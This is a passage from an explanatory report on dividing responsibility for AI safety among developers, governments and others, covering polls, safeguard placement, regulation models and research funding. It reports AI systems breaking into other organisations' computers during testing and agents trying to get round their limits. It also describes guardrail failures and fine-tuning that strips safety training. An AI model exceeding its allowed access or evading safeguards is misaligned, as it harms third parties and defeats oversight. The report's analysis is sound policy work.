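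For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). These were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, users, providers of infrastructure such as computing power and data, "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and "affected stakeholders". Affected stakeholders are people whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly, such as a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI.

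General-purpose developers had a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors scored 4 or 5 on most of them. Affected people mostly scored 2 or 3, yet the panel judged them and users the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 on a similar scale for nearly every risk. One expert explained that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another thought governance actors had even more responsibility than companies because it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public". Some panel members dissented, particularly over how to divide the work between those who build a model and those who use it.

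Saeri and colleagues note that the same gap between the vulnerable and the responsible exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients depend on engineers, manufacturers and regulators. In those industries, compulsory standards and the threat of lawsuits push the responsible parties to act, but AI has few such mechanisms so far. The researchers also worry that the two most responsible groups could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason both to cut corners and to lobby for weaker rules.

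The scores are hard to turn into a division of labour because each one combines three ideas. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should lead the effort), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). These closely match the tests of duty, capability and causation. An expert might give developers a 5 because they cause the danger, and governments a 5 because they have a duty to protect people from it. An expert could also give both a 5 for stolen weights and have no opinion on who should vet the staff.

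The study also defines causal influence in two different ways. In the introduction, the researchers describe an actor with causal influence as one that allows harm to happen by failing to act. In their results, they define it as causing or contributing to harm. A government that did nothing about model weight security would clearly have causal influence under the first definition, but might not under the second.

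Nobody asked the panel's members which safeguards work or how much they would cost, so the results can't identify the least-cost avoider. The panel didn't score legitimacy separately either, though it came up in the comments. One expert rated governance actors highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups of people, on the grounds that only those actors have the authority to set binding standards.

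The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 of them, about 20%, completed the survey. The rest of the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. About 79% of the panel lived in Europe or North America. Only nine members reported working for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, compared with 102 at universities. The panel was therefore assigning most of the work to other people. Insiders might know more about what companies and governments can do, but they would also have a motive to assign the work to someone else.

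These weaknesses affect the exact scores more than the broad pattern. A different panel might score developers or governments a point higher or lower, but it would be unlikely to give the main responsibility to the people affected by AI. The choice between developers and governments is much less certain. As Saeri and colleagues say, most of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, so more data wouldn't settle it.

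### What the public thinks

In 2026 the pollster YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible when AI systems gain unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing, as had recently happened. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the organisation whose computers the AI had broken into. YouGov's summary of the results gave no sample size or dates.

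YouGov also asked what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Among respondents, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

People can blame the company and still want the government to act. Only 8% held the government most responsible, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 53% wanted stricter government regulation without holding the government most responsible.

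The company also stood out because people had to pick whoever was *most* responsible. Someone who thought the company slightly more responsible than the government gave the same answer as someone who thought the government blameless. The Delphi experts, by contrast, could give both the company and the government a 5. The British result is therefore compatible with the public holding much the same view as the experts.

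In American polls, the answers depend heavily on whether people can choose more than one party. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey that asked who should create the rules for companies developing AI. Of those surveyed, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% thought each company should write its own. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen both. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Many people evidently want one party to write the rules and another to do the testing.

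The tie between government and industry breaks in government's favor when people have to choose between them. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question, and oversight had a clear lead in all of them.

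In a survey by the polling firm Verasight, 49% of respondents wanted the government to have the final say in AI safety disputes with AI companies, and 15% wanted the companies to have it (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). The question, which appears in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, was about people's "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. In the same survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

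Confidence in the government's ability to do the job doesn't seem to be why Americans hold these views. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that, in a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and 59% had little or none in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". When Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to judge whether a model is safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither.

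Together, the polls suggest that people judge legitimacy and capability separately. Many want the government to have the last word because they think the decision belongs to it, even though they doubt its competence. Their doubts also depend on who is in office. In 2024, before the presidency changed hands, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government. By 2026, the figures were 74% for Democrats and 61% for Republicans.

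Public dissatisfaction with the government's record on regulating AI is another reason to ask it to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July. Asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68% answered too little and 8% too much. The centre used a probability sample, which is a better guide to public opinion than a panel of volunteers.

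But "the government" is itself made up of many actors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, an earlier survey of 1,330 Americans from 17 February to 20 March, found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. Another 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute found that half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law.

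Polls like these are useful evidence about an arrangement's legitimacy because they show whether people would accept it, but they can't show whether it would work. They also leave out people outside the two countries who share the risk.

### An allocation by control

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, offers a more practical division of labour than the Delphi scores. The specialised AI committee of the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, produced the report. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the Delphi study. The writing group came from Chinese institutions. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and other companies contributed content or comments,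 so some of the firms with duties under the proposal had a chance to influence it. The writers say the report doesn't represent the position of any institution or country.

They propose that each party's responsibilities should match its actual control over models and their uses, its access to information and its capacity to respond. This is mainly the capability test. It leads to the following allocation:

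- Governments set requirements for high-risk uses, hold others to account and coordinate the response to major risks.
- Businesses evaluate their systems, reduce the risks, keep records and respond to incidents, both when they develop AI and when they apply it.
- Research institutions, evaluation bodies and standards organisations develop methods, verify claims independently and disclose conflicts of interest.
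- International organisations connect different countries' standards and help with reporting across borders.
- Users, the public and civil society groups report harm and take part in oversight.

Like the Delphi panel, the World Internet Conference gives the heaviest duties to companies and governments. But it groups standards bodies with researchers, as suppliers of evidence and expertise, whereas the Delphi study scored them together with governments as "governance actors", so they shared the governments' high scores. The example of the stolen weights suggests that the conference is right, because a standards body, unlike a government, can't enforce what it writes.

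The conference's list also makes it easier to notice when somebody isn't doing their part, because people can check whether a company keeps incident records but can't check a score of 5 for responsibility. But the list doesn't rank the parties or name anyone to step in when one of them fails, so the problem of many hands remains. It also leaves out military AI, where a government may be the customer whose demands create the risk.

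Matching responsibility to capacity creates another problem, because many governments have little capacity. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable controls on how people deploy AI. If duties followed existing capacity, a government could avoid the duty to inspect AI companies by never hiring inspectors. The World Internet Conference recommends training and shared testing tools for countries that lack them, which would help governments that want to inspect companies but can't. Governments that don't want to would need pressure from their own voters.

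## Choosing where safeguards go: in the model or in the world around it

Applying the World Internet Conference's rule that responsibility should follow control requires first deciding where a safeguard should go. That choice determines who has control, because only a developer can train its model to refuse a request, and only an email provider can scan all the messages that reach its customers.

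The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, because safety depends largely on where and how people use it. Most people, they argued, assumed otherwise. Companies were spending heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Researchers were trying to make models' refusals harder to get round, some safety advocates wanted to restrict open models, and policymakers wanted to know how much training computation makes a model dangerous.

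### The phishing email

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person, using public information about them. Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email telling an accountant that a project is due tonight and that she must open the attached file. The argument then goes like this:

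1. The text is an ordinary work email, and a real colleague might send the same words.
2. The harm comes from the attachment, which the criminal adds later and the model never sees.
3. The model therefore can't tell the criminal's request from the colleague's.
4. To make the model refuse the criminal, the developer would have to make it refuse the colleague too, along with most people who write emails for a living.
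5. The defence therefore belongs where somebody can see the attachment or the link, in email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses.

This problem differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might fix jailbreaks one day, but the criminal in the example doesn't need a jailbreak, because he asks for nothing that the model's rules forbid.

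They made the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context. They cited research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They allowed a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and memorised copyrighted text is a similar case. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent at first, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because users lose much less when a model refuses those than when it refuses to write emails.

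That correction weakens the general claim more than they acknowledged. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, missing context doesn't settle where the safeguard should go. That also depends on how much harm the refusal prevents and how many legitimate users it frustrates. For phishing, these considerations clearly favour the email filter, but they may not for other hazards.

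Narayanan and Kapoor still saw a use for red teaming. They wanted testers to find out what attackers can newly do with a model, so that defenders have time to prepare, instead of asking whether anyone can misuse it, since someone always can. They also wanted outsiders to lead this work. A developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous answers and avoid bad press, but if it finds that the model can run a whole hacking campaign, it may have no way to prevent that and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing the model anyway.

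*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops the argument further. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and expects AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. It again places the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, and recommends making society more resilient rather than trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. The weakness of this approach is that defences take time to develop. Email filters are good now, but they have had a couple of decades to improve, and a defence against a new kind of attack may not exist when the model comes out.

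Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that moving defences downstream shifts the burden onto everyone else. For example, people may no longer be able to trust a realistic photograph. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of that burden, since developers profit from the good uses, but saw no legal tool that would make them do so.

### When the model is the right place

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. He thought choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because both accept exceptions, though they differ over how many there are.

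Biological weapons are the most important case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard part was getting materials, growing a pathogen without catching it and spreading it. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask would be about general biology, so a developer could be sure of not helping only by making the model refuse all bioengineering questions. But blocking just the most dangerous questions may still prevent a great deal of harm, even though it will frustrate some virologists and fail to stop some terrorists.

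The hazard has also grown since they wrote. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Their case for releasing these models depends on safeguards that block answers that would give such help.

These safeguards only partly work. In a pilot test published in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models for help preparing attacks, as a malicious actor might. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help despite the guardrails. The article distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that help it gives. If that's right, two equally capable models can differ a lot in how dangerous they are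 to release, and the developer is responsible for the difference.

Developers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for good or harm, so that a verified virologist could get help that an unverified user couldn't. The proposal is only high-level, and checking identities can be hard. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety* reports that the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone.

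OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its own answer would be safe rather than to guess why the user wants it. The model can then give a general answer when a detailed one would be dangerous.

A company that hosts a model can also look at all the requests an account makes. One request for an urgent email looks ordinary, but an account that requests 500 of them, each to a different accountant, looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this much easier than building safety into the model, because analysts can examine hundreds of requests and use an actual attack as evidence of intent. They wanted to require everyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

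Identity checks, output filters and account monitoring all sit outside the model's weights, but the developer usually runs them. Someone can therefore accept every step of the phishing argument and still expect the developer to do a lot.

### Starting from the harm

Asking whether a particular component is safe can lead each company to improve its own part without reducing the harm. The alternative is to start with the harm, list every point where somebody could interrupt it, and ask who could best do so at each. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, writing in 2009 about labour, human rights and environmental standards, suggested looking for independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. They thought companies often lacked independence and represented few people beyond their own economic stakeholders.

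Safeguards against sexual images made or shared without consent can go both in the model and in the world around it. The firm that compiles a training dataset can remove such images once, for every model that uses the data. A model developer can filter what its model produces. Neither is well placed to decide which pictures are abusive, so charities that work with victims keep databases of reported images for companies to check against. Payment firms can cut off sites that sell the images, and search engines can stop listing them. In 2024, companies of all these kinds made voluntary commitments to the White House to help. The following year, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove an image when its subject reports it.

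No single company in that chain could have solved the problem, but each could do something useful. In voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise a developer to take on a task when it has substantially better information or capability than others in the chain, or when it has, or could develop, enough of these to act constructively.

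The second condition makes the rule much more demanding than finding the least-cost avoider, which would usually give the job to one party. An email provider is better than a developer at stopping phishing, but the developer still has to monitor its accounts because monitoring would also help. The words about opportunity also close the loophole in the World Internet Conference's rule, because a developer can't avoid a task by staying incapable of it.

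Several parties may qualify for the same task, so the problem of many hands remains. Because the guidance is voluntary, the developer also judges for itself what it is capable of.

### When someone else changes the model

A developer may build good safeguards and then lose control of them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is a study of firms and individuals who modify a model somebody else built. Many fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of data, for example to make it better at law or medicine.

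Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. Researchers have found that even training a model on harmless, commonly used data may weaken its refusals by accident. Modification can also make a model more capable. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

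When a downstream firm modifies a model, the firm and the original developer each have only part of the knowledge needed to keep it safe. The developer can't predict every modification, and the downstream firm often can't see how the developer trained the model or tell when its own changes have damaged a safeguard. A regulator would struggle to supervise the downstream firms directly because there are so many. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

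Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Governments could regulate downstream firms, which would let them act against a firm that strips out safeguards but could overwhelm start-ups with paperwork. They could make the original developer manage the risk by checking customers, restricting modifications and leaving a safety margin in its tests. These rules would apply to fewer companies, but they might encourage developers to ban useful modifications or spy on customers. Or governments could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new rules.

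They recommend at least voluntary guidance, and duties on the original developer whenever governments regulate these models, as the EU has begun to do. Duties on downstream firms might come later, if harm from modified models becomes common. Those duties would cover only firms that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think they had made it unacceptably risky. Such firms would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. This order seems sensible because verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, though that may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

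The original developer loses most of its options if it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't filter answers, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Fast Company Middle East's two examples show the difference. Anthropic was able to withdraw its models from everyone in June 2026. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, and nobody can recall copies of them.

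The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to put its safeguards in place before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may work better than training the model to refuse, because fine-tuning can't uncover what the model never learned. It can also test what happens when someone tries to remove the safeguards, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous.

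Narayanan and Kapoor thought that open and closed release might not differ much in safety if the best defences lie outside the model. They recommended measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. Using this measure, they and their collaborators found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from fake intimate images. The finding on software flaws is now old, and the order to Anthropic suggests that the US government takes the cyber risk from newer models more seriously. The method still makes sense because it can produce a different answer when the risks change.

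For biological weapons, marginal risk could be very large. A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons. It estimates that releasing them openly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping these abilities in well-guarded closed models. This is one writer's guess, and most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. The post also argues that openness might still save lives overall by speeding up safety research and alerting the public to greater dangers later.

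### Rules for downstream firms alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show mathematically, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, that placing the legal duty on the firm closest to the customer can make a product less safe than having no rule at all, even though that firm knows how people will use the product.

In the model, a developer first brings a product up to some level of safety, and a downstream firm then adapts it and can make it safer. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue in a proportion agreed beforehand. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. A regulator can set a minimum for either firm. Both firms maximise profit and foresee how the other will react, and if either withdraws, neither earns anything.

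Suppose the product's revenue equals its final safety, the two firms split that revenue equally, and adding an amount *x* of safety costs a firm *x*². Without any rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25, giving the product a final safety of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

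Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer do nothing and rely on the downstream firm to reach 0.40 alone. That costs the downstream firm 0.16 out of its revenue of 0.20, leaving a profit of 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The developer gets 0.20 for no work, more than the 0.1875 it earns by contributing to safety. Without the rule, doing nothing would have earned it only 0.125, because the downstream firm would have stopped at 0.25.

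| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer minimum of 0.50 and downstream minimum of 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would earn too little by relying on it. A minimum moderately above 0.50 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invested in performance as well as safety, and again found that downstream rules backfired when the minimum was slightly below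 the unregulated level.

When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both firms, the product becomes safer and both earn more. They couldn't rely on a private promise to do the same, because once the developer had added its 0.50, the downstream firm could add only 0.25. That would raise the downstream firm's earnings from 0.25 to 0.3125 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would foresee this and never start. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

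The result depends on buyers paying for safety. A hospital will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes in patients' notes, so the developer has a reason to invest in accuracy and could later cut that investment. Few customers will pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. If nobody pays for that kind of safety, the developer has no investment in it for a weak downstream rule to reduce.

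The model also treats the two firms' work as interchangeable, although a hospital software company can't easily find weaknesses hidden in somebody else's AI model. In his Fast Company Middle East article, Benjamin Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. But it gives regulators a good reason to ask what the developer will stop doing if they place a duty on its customers.

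### Four hazards compared

The best place for a safeguard varies with the hazard, and so does the party in control of it.

| Hazard | Best place for the main safeguard | Who controls it | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses | Email providers and employers | The company hosting the model watches for suspicious accounts |
| Help with biological weapons | The model's training, and the filters and identity checks around it | The developer, until it releases the weights | Suppliers check who is buying dangerous materials |
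| A biased hiring tool | Checks on how the tool treats real applicants | The employer and the firm that sold the tool | The developer tests for general biases and reports them |
| A model acting outside its instructions | Limits on what the system can reach, as well as training | Whoever runs the system sets the limits, and the developer does the training | Monitoring that can stop the system quickly |

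Safeguards against biological weapons belong near the model partly because later defences are so uncertain. An email provider can miss one message and improve its filter over millions more, but a society that fails to stop a pandemic may not get a second chance. Checks on laboratory supplies are still worth having, particularly because they also work against someone using an open-weight model.

The developer of a hiring tool may have trained a biased model, but it doesn't see who applied, how the employer ranked them or whom it rejected. The employer does, and can compare how the tool treats different groups. Biased hiring is also the hazard governments have the most experience with. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, advise policymakers to work out where the past decade of AI policy remains relevant and where general-purpose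 models need something new. Much of the older work should still apply to a tool with a single known purpose.

The phishing argument is weakest for a model that acts outside its instructions. When a model breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, it commits the harmful act itself, so the problem isn't that it couldn't tell a malicious person would misuse its work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents, though they agreed that people should look at the whole system there too. A business that installs an AI agent can withhold passwords and block its internet access, but usually can't retrain it. If the agent keeps trying to get round those limits, the business has to switch it off or wait for the developer to fix it.

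## Doing the research

A developer can fix an agent that keeps getting around its limits only if someone has worked out why it does so and what would stop it. Companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do this research. Published papers give an initial idea of how much each does, but they leave out the work that companies don't publish.

### Who publishes and who gets cited

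Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies and six American universities. They gathered papers on generative AI, mainly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025, using a public research database and the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. With a language model's help, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations.

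The table gives their figures for all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| **All six universities** | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

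The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations. Google DeepMind also published more papers than any single university, which no other company did. Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. On those subjects, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any university.

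The companies' lead is probably larger than the table shows. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data left out the citations, about 13,000 of them, to OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

The same paper also illustrates the limits of counting citations. It describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. RLHF made chatbots better behaved, but it also made them much better products, and many of the researchers who cite the paper are probably more interested in the second effect. A citation is evidence that somebody used or discussed a paper, but only weak evidence that the paper made anyone safer. Strauss and colleagues add that universities often work out the basic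 ideas that companies later refine, so a company's paper can get credit for other people's ideas.

### What the papers leave out

The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. Universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper overall, but about six for each company paper on medicine and on misinformation. Nobody had studied the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, and only four papers in the database examined the moderation and filtering that companies use every day.

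The companies came closest to the universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. This fits Laufer and colleagues' model, in which firms invest in the kinds of safety that buyers pay for. Customers complain when a chatbot invents a legal case, but their compulsive use of it is good for business.

But commercial motives can't explain everything, because the universities neglected most of the same subjects. Strauss and colleagues partly blame people worried about existential risk, who they think taught both companies and universities to treat the model itself as the danger. Another, simpler reason universities neglect what happens after release is that they can't see the records.

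The search would miss a paper that studied one of these subjects using different terms. The researchers also left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, which often discuss risks such as persuasion.

Companies may also have done research they never published. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the change to around 2022, when companies began turning their research into products and tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher there said optimistic claims faced a "much, much lower bar" than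 claims about the downsides. Both spoke only about OpenAI. If they are right, outsiders can't tell whether the company has never studied addiction or has studied it and not published the results.

Companies also hold back research to avoid helping competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' scores over time for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the decision "took some consideration" because the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). TechCrunch reported that outsiders still couldn't verify the scores, which came from OpenAI's private code (relayed in InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

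### How many people do the work

One estimate from September 2025 put the AI safety field at about 600 full-time technical posts and 500 others in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The person who made it used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

The technical list has 40 posts at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies have about 15% of the total, so on these numbers a small minority of the field's researchers wrote most of its best-known papers. The UK AISI had 50 posts, more than any company.

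These numbers are rough. The list includes one nonprofit twice, and it credits a Cambridge centre with 25 policy posts, though a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. More seriously, the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar work without using the label, and probably many researchers in China. A separate keyword search of preprints (papers released online before peer review) found 3,813 on AI safety in 2025, or about six for every technical post on the list. Even if the listed researchers publish a lot and the search included some loosely related papers, many people outside the listed organisations must be contributing.

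### Who pays for independent research

Grants listed in a 2026 dataset on the field's history add up to about $415 million from philanthropists, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund run by the AI industry since 2005. For that whole period, the totals don't support the dataset's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The funders' figures also make the claim doubtful for recent years. In 2023, the two biggest philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $88 million between them. The British government's taskforce was worth about $125 million, so governments were ahead that year if the whole sum counts towards the year ministers announced it. After that, philanthropy seems to have led again. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had put more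 than $205 million into the field since January 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $59 million in 2024 and 2025. Apart from the British taskforce, government funding in the dataset totals about $214 million, some of it for programmes lasting four or five years.

Both sides of the comparison include more than research. The total for Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of Transformer itself, includes policy groups, and the government institutes spend part of their money on testing. It is safer to say that governments have become a second large source of money for a field that once depended on a few donors. A second source matters because donors can fail. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million in 2022 and had paid out only $18.7 million to named AI safety projects when the exchange collapsed that November.

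Britain is the largest public funder in the dataset. The UK AISI has a budget of about £50 million a year, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk science, has set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The American government has spent far less on its equivalent. The dataset records $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions the same sum for its successor, CAISI, in September 2026.

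Some research also draws on both public and private money. According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AISI created. OpenAI said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial to everyone.

These totals exclude what companies spend on their own researchers. The dataset shows only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour, yet researchers posted 657 preprints on it in 2025. The missing company spending probably explains this mismatch. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for much of the work themselves, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in it.

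### Which research needs a frontier model

When OpenAI announced the grant, it argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it is plainly right about some research questions. Researchers can study other questions with far fewer resources.

| Research question | What the researcher needs | Who can do it |
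|---|---|---|
| What would it mean, mathematically or legally, for an AI system to be safe? | Nothing from a developer | Anyone with the expertise |
| Can criminals misuse a released model? | An ordinary account | Anyone, within the developer's terms of use |
| How do a model's inner workings produce its answers? | The weights, though an open model is enough to develop methods | Universities and nonprofits for open models, developers for closed ones |
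| Did training reward a model for deceiving people? | Training data and versions of the model saved during training | The developer and anyone it lets in |
| Do people come to depend on a chatbot? | Records of use over months, or volunteers who share theirs | Developers most easily, outsiders slowly and on a smaller scale |

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing tests fall into the second row and needed no special access. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join the industry to work on the best models. But Transformer adds that some employees report having little more access than academics.

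Universities have other advantages. They employ doctors, lawyers and psychologists who can recognise harm in their own fields, and they don't need a communications department to approve their conclusions. A medical school can study how its hospital uses a chatbot without asking the developer. But a university can't afford to train a frontier model. In 2025 that took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer.

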